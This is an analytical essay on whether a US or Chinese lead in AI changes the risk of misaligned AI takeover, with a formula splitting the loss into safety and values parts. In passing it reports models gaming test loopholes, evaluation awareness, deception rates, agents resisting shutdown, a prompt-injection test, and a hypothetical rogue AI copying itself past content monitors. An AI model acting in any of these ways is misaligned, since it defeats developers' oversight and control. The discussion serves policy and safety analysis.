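# Rival AI Developers' Safety Practices and the Risk of Misaligned AI if a Rival Wins

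## The claim and its parts

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence that can do most mental work, and many people in each country fear what happens if the other builds it first. Another fear is that AI systems may come to act on goals nobody gave them, and that people may lose the power to stop them. Public debate usually treats the first fear as geopolitics and the second as AI safety.

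The risk of a rival winning and the risk of misaligned AI overlap, because whoever wins the race will also have decided how carefully to build the winning system. A careless winner may lose control of it. "China wins" (or "America wins") can therefore mean either that the winning side runs the future according to its own values, or that its AI has escaped control and it hardly matters which country built it. To judge how bad a rival's victory would be, one needs to know how likely each kind of outcome is, which can't be determined from the rival's values alone.

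People who worry about a Chinese victory do not always know whether they are worried about AI takeover or Chinese values. In an online discussion titled *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* ("x risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), one participant thought the usual concern was a less valuable future under Chinese control and had little to do with AI takeover. Another had heard the same person give takeover as the main reason at one time and Chinese values at another, depending on who was listening. The distinction matters because assessing the worry about values requires evidence from politics and history, while assessing the risk of takeover requires evidence about what developers do in their laboratories and what governments would make them do.

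### The terms

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier developers train a model rather than writing out its goals line by line. In training, an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs score well. The resulting system may do what the developer intended, or it may have picked up some other aim that happened to produce high scores in training. Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

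Small cases of misalignment are familiar. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that models now more often exploit loopholes in the tests developers set them, pursuing a high score without doing the task. The large case is misaligned takeover, in which misaligned AI, and no human group, ends up in control. The step before it is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A dictator seizing power with the help of obedient AI, however terrible, is not misaligned takeover, because the AI does what its owner wants.

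Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Along with testing and monitoring, it takes money, computing power and time that a company could have spent on making its model more capable or releasing it sooner. Much of the argument about rivals depends on who would give up these resources for safety, and how much they would have to give up.

Outsiders can learn about some of developers' safety practices from documents and tests. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and add that most such measures are still voluntary. When a developer releases a model, it may also publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

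The tests are safety evaluations, which check a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a typical one. The testers had a model work as an office assistant in a simulated workplace, with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They hid hostile instructions in that material and recorded how often the model abandoned its task to follow them. This test usefully measures how well a model resists attackers, but a model could pass it and still have unwanted goals of its own.

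Testing for misalignment directly is harder. The tester wants to know how a model acts when nothing prompts it to behave well, but the model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change its behavior. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### The developers and the distance between them

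The most relevant American developers are Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), which has a large British arm. Meta and xAI also build large models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). The Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

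A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. In late 2026 the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by about half a year, though estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the same model four months behind on a set of narrow hacking tasks.

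Moonshot's Kimi K3 then appeared in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took it as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. Soon after, in a joint British and American government test, it performed well below the top American models at hacking. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire interpreted that result as a lag of about six months. More recent news suggests that the gap is widening. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai's next flagship is behind schedule, and Moonshot expects to release models half as often if it loses access to computing power abroad. All these figures compare released models and leave out any still inside the laboratories.

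### Splitting the loss

Here, the home side is the speaker's own country and the rival side is its competitor. Rival victory means that the rival side's developers are the first to reach decisive AI capability, after which nobody else can catch up or resist.

Four numbers are enough to separate the two fears. Let r_H be the chance that a home-led project ends in misaligned takeover, and r_R the same chance for a rival-led project. Let V_H be the value of the future if the home side wins and humans stay in control, and V_R the value if the rival wins and humans stay in control. Takeover gets the value 0, whichever side built the system. A misaligned AI pursues goals that neither government chose, so there is little reason to value the two cases differently.

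A home victory is then worth (1 − r_H)V_H on average, and a rival victory (1 − r_R)V_R. The loss from rival victory is the difference between them. Adding and subtracting (1 − r_R)V_H and collecting terms gives

Loss = (r_R − r_H)V_H + (1 − r_R)(V_H − V_R)

The term containing r_R − r_H is the safety part, which is the home side's loss because the rival is more likely to let its AI escape. The term containing V_H − V_R is the values part, which is the loss from living in the rival's future. The values part counts only to the extent that the rival keeps control of its AI long enough to bring that future about.

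Suppose V_H = 1, V_R = 0.6, r_H = 0.3 and r_R = 0.5. A home victory is worth 0.7 and a rival victory 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the loss is 0.4. The safety part is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the values part is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so half the loss comes from the rival's higher risk of misaligned AI rather than from its values.

If the rival is instead the more careful developer, with r_R = 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, a rival victory is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.22. The values part grows to 0.32, because the rival is now more likely to keep control and so its values are more likely to affect the outcome. The safety part is −0.1. Someone with these beliefs should still prefer a home victory, but they could not give AI safety as the reason, because safety now favours the rival.

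The split is less solid than the total. The formula changes the risk first, holding values at the home level, and then changes the values. It is just as legitimate to go the other way round, which gives

Loss = (r_R − r_H)V_R + (1 − r_H)(V_H − V_R)

With the numbers from the first example, the total is again 0.4, but the safety part is now 0.12 and the values part 0.28. The 0.08 that moved results from both causes together, and no fact about the world determines which one it should be assigned to. Averaging the two orders attributes two-fifths of the loss to safety and three-fifths to values. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* gave roughly the same split for a Chinese victory, but the match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here. Because the split depends on the order, a statement like "about half of my worry is misalignment" is vague even if the speaker's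 underlying beliefs are exact.

V_R = 0.6 is an assumption used only to illustrate the arithmetic. A reader who thinks the two human-controlled futures are equally good should set V_R to 1, which makes the safety part the whole loss. A reader who prefers the rival's system can set it above 1. Some people fear that life under the rival would be worse than no human future at all, which makes V_R negative. With V_R = −0.5, cutting the risk that the rival's AI takes over from 0.5 to 0.2 makes a rival victory worse, because people become more likely to live under the rival's rule. Anyone who puts V_R above zero should want the rival to be as careful as possible, including if it wins.

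Each of the two risks, r_R and r_H, is also an average over the developers on that side who might come first, weighted by their chances of doing so. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions and a changing group of dozens in China. Each risk is conditional on that side winning. If China wins, the race was probably close, and a close race may make everyone less careful.

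The loss also does not measure what any particular policy would achieve. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that the choice is more often whether China gets advanced AI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve, and that hardly anyone gets to choose which of the two countries has it. A policy that moves the date by a few months changes the chance of a rival victory by some fraction, so it affects only that fraction of the loss.

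### The view from the other side

The formula is not specific to any country. A reader in Beijing can treat China as the home side and make the same argument about American laboratories, that their AI might escape and that, if it does not, the future will follow American values. The table does this for both earlier examples. Each reader assigns a value of 1 to a future under their own side's control and 0.6 to a future under the other side's.

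| Takeover risk if the US leads | Takeover risk if China leads | Reader | Safety part | Values part | Loss if the other side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | American | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Chinese | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | American | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Chinese | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

If Chinese AI development is riskier than American development, a Chinese reader who accepts this has little to lose from an American victory, even if they dislike American values as much as an American reader dislikes Chinese ones. If American development is riskier, the Chinese reader has more to fear than the American does.

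The American and Chinese readers can disagree about values indefinitely without either being mistaken. But the risk of an AI takeover from each country's laboratories doesn't depend on who is estimating it. If the American is sure that Chinese laboratories are more dangerous and the Chinese reader is sure of the reverse, they can't both be right. Each has an obvious motive to believe that their own country's laboratories are safer. Both readers assign a takeover a value of 0.

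### Three views of the risk

Views on how the takeover risk depends on the winner fall into three groups. One holds that a Chinese victory would raise the risk of misaligned AI. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* laid out the argument in three steps: keeping very powerful AI under control is possible, it requires a real but manageable sacrifice, and American companies are much more likely to make that sacrifice. The participant found the last step reasonable but thought the first was unlikely. If control is impossible with any sacrifice a developer would accept, the takeover risk is close to 1 whichever country wins.

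The opposing view is that Chinese development could be as safe or safer, mainly because the state may be more willing to intervene. The person who opened the discussion expected that governments would at some point have to shut down or take over popular and profitable AI projects, and doubted that the United States would be the one to do so.

The remaining view is that how close the race is matters more than who leads it. A developer with a rival a few weeks behind has no time for safety, whatever its nationality and however good its intentions.

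These views differ on questions of fact. How much extra work does it take to make advanced AI safe, and would a developer with a comfortable lead use it to do that work? Do American developers now promise, test and publish more than Chinese ones, do their models behave better, and does any of this reflect what happens inside the companies? Could either government stop a dangerous project, and would it want to if the other side were close behind? The hardest question is whether developers' practices in 2026 are good evidence of how the winner would behave, since the winner may be a different company, under different pressure and perhaps under state control.

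## The view that a Chinese victory would raise the risk of misaligned AI

People who hold this view think American developers are more likely than Chinese ones to do the work that keeps advanced AI under control, and that an American victory would therefore make AI takeover less likely. This claim is narrower than the claim that America should win. Its best-known proponents have mostly made it in passing, within longer arguments about democracy and military power.

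### Who holds it

Leopold Aschenbrenner published an early version of this argument in June 2024, in his book-length *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and according to Lawfare he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* discusses the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. He expects an "intelligence explosion" before then, when AI systems do AI research themselves and improve very quickly. He writes that during this period the leading developer may have to stop for six months to make sure it can trust its systems, or move a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research. A developer with a two-year lead could do either, but one with a two-month lead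 would have "no margin at all for safety".

He says much less about whether Chinese developers are careless. He comes closest when he warns that China could steal an American system, apply "less caution" than the United States and reach superintelligence first. But he thinks some of the caution China skipped would have been needless regulation and delay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first argued from the balance of power between countries. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his January 2025 essay on chip exports, in which he hoped that China would fall behind without millions of chips and that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The quoted passage does not mention AI escaping control. Soon afterwards, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked him how he reconciled this with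 years of warnings, including his own, about the dangers of racing. He answered that the two did not really conflict, because if the countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that democracies deny autocracies chips for a few years and "spend" the resulting buffer on building AI more carefully. He admitted that taking time over safety is in real tension with staying ahead.

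Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the claim about Chinese developers directly. It says that more and more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles worry about safety, but that Chinese safety practices still lag behind American ones. Its evidence is that Chinese companies publish few tests, that their models comply too readily with malicious requests, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Most of this evidence concerns misuse, such as a person asking for help with a weapon, so it bears on misalignment only indirectly, as a sign of how careful a company is in general.

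Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (mid-2026) returns to military power and repression as the reasons democracies should lead. It treats loss of control separately, as a risk that outside testers should check for in every large model before release.

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from the chip controls it recommends, so it is worth looking for the same view among people with less at stake. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, is one example. The author, Oscar Delaney, is not American and asks himself whether his support for the American side is just a product of his friendships and travels. He concludes that it is not, partly because he expects a Chinese lead to mean, by default, that the leading project puts less effort into preventing takeover. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

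In April 2025 a forum user called Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had ever justified that assumption. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and USG is the US government. Most of the replies compared the two governments. One commenter objected that the first question is whether a country's laboratories look likely to produce an aligned superintelligence at all. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay, took up the same problem and reached an ambivalent conclusion, though its author had started from the usual assumption that America must win.

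### The argument in premises

*Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* makes a three-step argument, written below as premises with the conclusion added.

1. People can keep superintelligent AI under control.
2. Doing so has a safety cost, in money, computing power or delay.
3. American developers are more likely than Chinese ones to pay it.
4. So an American victory makes misaligned takeover less likely.

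A little algebra shows how the premises depend on each other. Let p be the chance that a developer who pays the safety cost keeps control of its AI, and q the chance for a developer who does not pay. Let a_H and a_R be the chances that the American and the Chinese winner would pay. The American takeover risk is then r_H = 1 − a_H·p − (1 − a_H)·q, the Chinese risk r_R has the same form with a_R, and subtracting one from the other leaves

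r_R − r_H = (a_H − a_R)(p − q)

This difference in risk determines the safety part of the loss from a Chinese victory. If p = 0.5, q = 0.1, a_H = 0.6 and a_R = 0.3, the difference is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so a Chinese victory adds twelve percentage points of takeover risk. The view depends on both factors because they are multiplied, so even an enormous gap in carefulness would add no risk if care didn't reduce the risk.

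The first premise therefore requires p to be well above zero with methods that developers have or can find in time. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls control of much smarter AI an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and adds that things could easily go wrong during a fast intelligence explosion. The participant who set out the argument doubted this premise, and a commenter in *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to* thought the choice of country matters only if alignment succeeds to some extent. The more pessimistic critics think p and q are both close to zero. A commenter on the June 2026 essay summarized their position by calling the race a competition for the privilege of killing everyone. These critics can accept that American companies are more careful, but they think no current developer is careful enough for the difference to matter.

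Extreme optimism about alignment also undermines the argument. If AI turns out aligned without special effort, a Chinese victory is no more likely to produce misaligned AI than an American one. Any remaining preference for an American victory would then have to rest on values.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested that a developer who spent 5 percent more on safety than short-term commercial interest would dictate might reduce the risk of takeover to about 50 percent. Another participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* had cited him as believing that 5 percent would be enough, and Greenblatt corrected this, saying it would have a reasonable chance of being enough. The p = 0.5 used above comes from this estimate.

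Much lower estimates cover only the cost of complying with the safety laws under discussion in late 2025. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that safety testing would add about a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion to $75 billion. People who work in AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the added cost to about 1 percent. Nobody thinks compliance alone would make a superintelligence trustworthy, and Aschenbrenner's six-month halt would cost far more.

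The size of the safety burden also matters for the third premise. If it is 1 percent, a Chinese company could bear it almost as easily as an American one, which shrinks a_H − a_R. If it is a six-month delay and a competitor is close behind, perhaps neither company would accept it. The argument is strongest for burdens in between, which would deter the Chinese developer but not the American one.

The June 2026 essay concedes much of that third premise. It accepts that Chinese laboratories do not put the same time and care into safety, but denies that there is compelling evidence that their models are less safe in real use as a result, setting aside the fact that more of them are open. The essay also points out that American laboratories have never slowed down. In 2023 many prominent people signed a letter asking for a six-month halt on models stronger than GPT-4, and the companies ignored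 it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would not train GPT-5 "for some time", but the essay infers from press reports that OpenAI started on its next large model about two months later. That model came out as GPT-4.5, so his statement may have been literally true. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards.

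All of this lowers a_H without making Chinese developers more careful. Being slightly more careful than a careless rival reduces takeover risk only a little. With a_H = 0.15 and a_R = 0.05, the American developer is three times as likely to do the extra safety work, but the difference in takeover risk is only 0.04.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if the victory is final. If an American developer builds superintelligence safely and a Chinese one builds it carelessly a year later, the careless system still exists. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks people who favour racing what good it does to reach AGI first and then stand by while rivals catch up. *The Free World Must Prevail* proposes that the United States, once it is clear that it will win, offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread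 of superintelligence and common safety rules. Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty fanciful, because a few months' advantage would tempt either side to break it. His case for an American victory therefore also depends on the fairly hopeful political forecast that a government would use a brief period of dominance well.

*Against Aschenbrenner* raises the separate worry that framing AI development in terms of national security helps create the dangerous world it describes. If so, spreading the view that a Chinese victory would raise the risk of misaligned AI could leave American developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

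### Who works on the problem

Most of the arguments for the third premise are reasons to expect Chinese developers to be less careful in future, whatever their present record. Delaney's first reason is that most work on the risks of misaligned AI, and on possible remedies, has historically come from the West. His impression is that far fewer people in China deeply understand the problem.

The commenter who wanted to look at laboratories before governments asked where China's counterparts are to the American and British government institutes that test AI, and to METR, a non-profit that does similar work. The commenter also asked which eminent Chinese scientists have publicly warned about extinction, as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have in the West, and suspected that much Chinese "AI safety research" deals with chatbots that make things up or discuss forbidden political topics.

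Another commenter welcomed these questions because they concern the people who build Chinese AI, and cited a May 2024 survey of the field by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The survey documents discussion of AI safety in China, which sometimes extends to human extinction, though the commenter granted that this discussion is much less prominent than the American one. Anthropic, which has no motive to flatter Chinese laboratories, also reports that concern there is growing.

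Delaney acknowledges that part of the gap reflects the West's general lead in AI research. This weakens the argument more than he allows, because a China that wins the race will have closed the general gap and may have closed much of the safety gap too. Its researchers can also read the published Western work. The argument keeps some force, though, because reading that work would not give China staff with practice in the methods or managers who think the methods are worth a delay.

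### Openness and dissent

A second commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions in a Chinese project, or about "warning shots", early incidents in which an AI system behaves dangerously without doing lasting harm. The commenter cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID as an example, and thought the American counterexample, the secret wartime project to build the atomic bomb, was too old to count for much.

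Someone replied that top laboratories publish little in either country and that the two are "equally opaque". Companies everywhere do choose what to publish, but the argument from censorship is mainly about what gets out against their wishes, through reporters, courts and former employees. A better reply is that outsiders can examine Chinese open-weight models directly, which they cannot do with closed American ones. But the weights do not include a record of what went wrong in training, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed.

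A more speculative argument is that censorship might teach Chinese models to deceive. Chinese law requires models to avoid or reshape certain political subjects, and a model trained to do this could later use the same skill to hide its own aims. The June 2026 essay reports that a search for evidence of this effect found none. In one comparison of open models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5 percent, against about 47 and 59 percent for two models from OpenAI. The comparison included no other American models, so it doesn't show how the strongest American systems would score, but it is evidence against the idea that censorship has made Chinese models unusually deceitful. The essay also argues that "deception" is the wrong word for a model declining to discuss a topic, as American models do when someone asks how to make drugs.

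The argument that China would have less dissent over AI safety is stronger. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* would not bet on a "Chinese Yudkowsky" if the party line were to go big on AI, and expected whistleblowers in the laboratories to face the same difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer who has spent decades warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A commenter noted that employees have resigned from OpenAI over safety and that staff at Google and Microsoft have protested against military contracts, and asked whether anything similar had happened at a Chinese AI company. The replies offered no example.

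A contributor to *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, who has run classes and discussion forums at a Chinese university, thinks Westerners overestimate Chinese censorship. In their experience, the list of censored topics is short, centres on the Uyghurs, Tibet, Taiwan, and criticism of the Communist Party and its leader, and does not include extinction risk from AI. This is probably right about seminars and books, but it offers less reassurance that an engineer could publish evidence that a model the government is counting on cannot be trusted, because doing so would amount to criticising the party's own project.

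The June 2026 essay says the engineer would have to speak "up" rather than "out". In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future, the US government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned model. A Chinese whistleblower would need to reach officials privately, and those officials would have to be willing to listen and able to understand. The essay compares this to Chernobyl, where nobody wanted to be the one who reported a problem, but raises the possibility that the comparison is only prejudice. A private warning could work faster than a public scandal if the official who received it wanted to hear it. If the official did not, the whistleblower would have no other route, whereas an American employee whose managers ignore a warning can still go to a newspaper, however much or little the law protects them afterwards.

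A related argument to the one about secrecy is that voters, courts, the press and non-profits can push an American project to be more careful. But free speech helps only if it leads to action. The June 2026 essay responds that no bill that would meaningfully help AI safety has passed, even though poll after poll shows that Americans are sceptical of AI. That is too strong, since Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. He also complains, however, that policymakers in Washington have largely rejected even the simple measures he favours.

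### Influence over the leading companies

The last supporting reason is that AI safety advocates in America have more influence over American companies than over Chinese ones. If they could persuade the leading company to pause, the pause could last until the runner-up caught up, so the further behind China is, the longer the pause could be. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* extends this argument to governments, saying that the United States would be more willing to propose an international halt if it had a comfortable lead. China would then be more willing to accept, because a halt would benefit the country that was behind and because a warning from the leader would seem less like a trick to make a competitor give up.

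This is a sensible reason for an American advocate to prefer that American companies lead, but it is not evidence that those companies are safer. A safety researcher in Beijing with friends at DeepSeek could make the same argument for a Chinese lead, and both could be right about their own influence. The argument also depends on the influence being real. The participant who made it listed an illusion of control over American laboratories among the less sensible motives for wanting America to win, and the companies' response to the 2023 letter suggests that the influence may be illusory.

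### Speakers who change their reasons

The participant who had heard the same people cite takeover risk on one occasion and Chinese values on another guessed that such speakers usually believe America should win for some third reason, and offer whichever justification they expect the listener to find most compelling. Another participant replied that this did not match their own experience. Nobody has counted how often it happens.

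Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI companies have pushed the story of a race with China and that this story serves their interests. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War".

But a person can also change emphasis honestly, since a speaker with two real reasons will naturally mention the one that interests the audience. Someone in the same discussion said that both considerations were substantial for them. The time an American lead would give for safety work mattered slightly more to them than the fear of Chinese rule, but they said the order might well reverse within six months. Switching emphasis also doesn't affect whether the premises are true, since a person can give a sound argument for a conclusion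 they reached in some other way. It does make declarations of concern poor evidence of how many people hold this view, or how firmly.

One can find out which reason matters to a speaker by asking what they would want if Chinese laboratories proved more careful. Someone who is really worried about AI takeover should then stop objecting to a Chinese victory, or even prefer it, while someone who is really worried about Chinese rule would still object.

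## The view that Chinese development could be as safe or safer

The main argument for this view is that the Chinese Communist Party works hard to stop anything in the country from becoming powerful enough to challenge it, and might treat an uncontrollable AI the same way. If so, the party's intolerance of rivals, the trait its critics dislike most, would make misaligned takeover less likely after a Chinese victory, though it would not make life under the party more attractive. The argument does not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to be more careful than Anthropic.

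### The argument from party control

Most of the argument comes from a May 2025 interview, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke with Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who studies the Chinese elite. Shih cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expects to oversee any large Chinese AI effort. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks the Communist Party fears that somebody, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take power from it, and that it therefore cares as much about being able to stop the technology as about having it.

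He expects the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping the system if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

The June 2026 essay that reached an ambivalent conclusion about an American victory took its central idea from this interview. Its author reasoned that the more power-hungry one believes the party to be, the more one can trust it on rogue AI. People in the industry talk of building "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", which a regime like China's would naturally see as an invasion. The essay adds that close government supervision, which *AI 2027* presents as a hopeful development for America, is already close to normal practice in China.

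There is good evidence that the party is worried about AI. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could immediately endanger the party's hold on power. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes, much as Shih does, that officials have little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that threatens the party.

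But the threats these officials describe are mostly people using obedient AI against the party. When Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug, Shih's example was an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin's essay lists six categories of risk, beginning with hostile forces spreading fake audio and video. Chen fears, among other things, that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest.

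The argument therefore also has to assume that controls built to catch subversion would catch an AI acting on its own. This is plausible, since a rogue AI would threaten the party whether or not a human enemy was behind it. But an official checking for banned content might not notice a model that writes acceptable propaganda while copying itself to another server.

### One authority over many companies

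Another argument is that the Chinese state could end racing among its own companies. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) suggests that the strongest pressure on American AI executives since ChatGPT has come from one another, though they often cite China as the reason they can't slow down. The journalist Chen Yuli (2026), in *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？*, an article asking why China is so quiet while America argues about AI doom, observes that nobody in the American system can slow the whole industry alone. Chen adds that perhaps nobody is accountable for the result, even though everyone is entitled to define the risk.

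Lee notes that every institution in China ultimately answers to the same party centre. A company that halts a dangerous project alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, but if the centre orders all of them to halt, each is only delayed. Because safety work would then put each company at less of a disadvantage, Chinese developers could end up doing more of it than American ones without being any more conscientious.

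Lee describes a tension within China's central government between the security ministry and internet regulator, which want control, and the planning and industry ministries, which want speed. A national programme aims to raise adoption of AI agents and similar products above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and local officials have their own reasons to show progress. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which examines how AI treaties might fail, cites a survey that found Chinese enforcement "selective and uneven", with regulators acting in campaigns when the party tells them to. Such campaigns can clean up an app store, but they are a poor defence against an accident that could happen in any laboratory at any time.

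Defenders can answer that only a few companies have the computing power to build a dangerous system, and that the party can watch a few companies closely when it cares to. That seems right, but the party can also order them all to hurry. Shih describes a system in which Xi Jinping makes the decisions in committees where no one dares to contradict him, and a Politburo member who is slow to carry them out risks being purged. In a race between independent companies, the most careless one may determine the risk for everybody. Centralisation replaces that company's judgement with Xi's, which is an improvement only if Xi is more careful about AI than the company would be.

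### What Chinese leaders and commentators believe

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has said that a Politburo member he talked with in China took the possibility of AI takeover seriously. He was probably referring to Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that Chen met Hinton and other visiting experts on 24 July 2025, called AI a strategic priority for the city and spoke of developing a robust governance framework. Chang and Hsiao's *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* reports that Hinton later told the Financial Times that many Chinese officials understand existential risk better than their Western counterparts, and mentioned his invitations to Shanghai and the engineering backgrounds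 of China's leaders.

Hinton has no company to promote, and his account shows that the argument has reached the top of the party. But it is weak evidence of what the leadership would do. A skilled politician has good reason to agree with a distinguished guest, and Chen is one of about two dozen Politburo members, none of whom, according to Shih, can set policy against Xi's wishes.

Published documents are somewhat better evidence. *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. *Emergency response measures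 for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could soon kill large numbers of people. That is a generous reading, since planners list many hazards they do not expect.

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, wrote in the Financial Times in November 2026 that Western commentators often describe American researchers as protecting humanity and China as protecting only the party. In the article's Arabic edition, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, Sacks (2026) accepts that party control and censorship are central to Chinese regulation but argues that observers who see nothing else miss the variety of Chinese opinion.

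Sacks cites a September 2026 report linked to China's internet regulator, which covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and recommends testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. A reader could mistake it for an American or European document. China's main standards body has also written a new safety framework in response to incidents that include AI agents resisting attempts to shut them down. AI companions can draw users into self-harm, and Sacks found companies so nervous about new rules on them that some had withdrawn their products from app stores.

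This shows that some people in the Chinese government think about AI escaping control, but not how much they can influence decisions. Lee, who works at an American think tank focused on technological competition, acknowledges many of the same developments but judges that the people concerned with frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. She thinks Chinese officials argue about control versus speed, rather than safety versus speed as Americans do.

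Others in China reject the warnings. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". An account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that talk of an AI doomsday feels remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. It describes a hypothetical in which Beijing simply shuts down a rogue AI, blacks out the internet and rounds up those responsible.

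Some of this hostility targets American proposals rather than the idea that AI could escape. Xi said in Washington that month that AI must stay under human control. Chinese experts also disagree with one another. According to Pekingnology's transcript of an event held by Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng Yi, one of the two Chinese speakers, agreed that AI poses an existential risk. A commentator at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, accepts that the warnings come from serious scientists but asks why, if the threat is truly existential, humanity has not united even to survive.

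Other commentators see the danger in American companies. Chen Yuli describes several researchers who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026 with public warnings, including one who accused Anthropic of gambling with everyone's lives. Li Yong, an analyst quoted in the same article, says that Chinese models still lag behind the best foreign ones, so extreme risks are further off in China and regulators there concentrate on problems they can already see. By this reasoning, the companies closest to losing control of an AI system are American.

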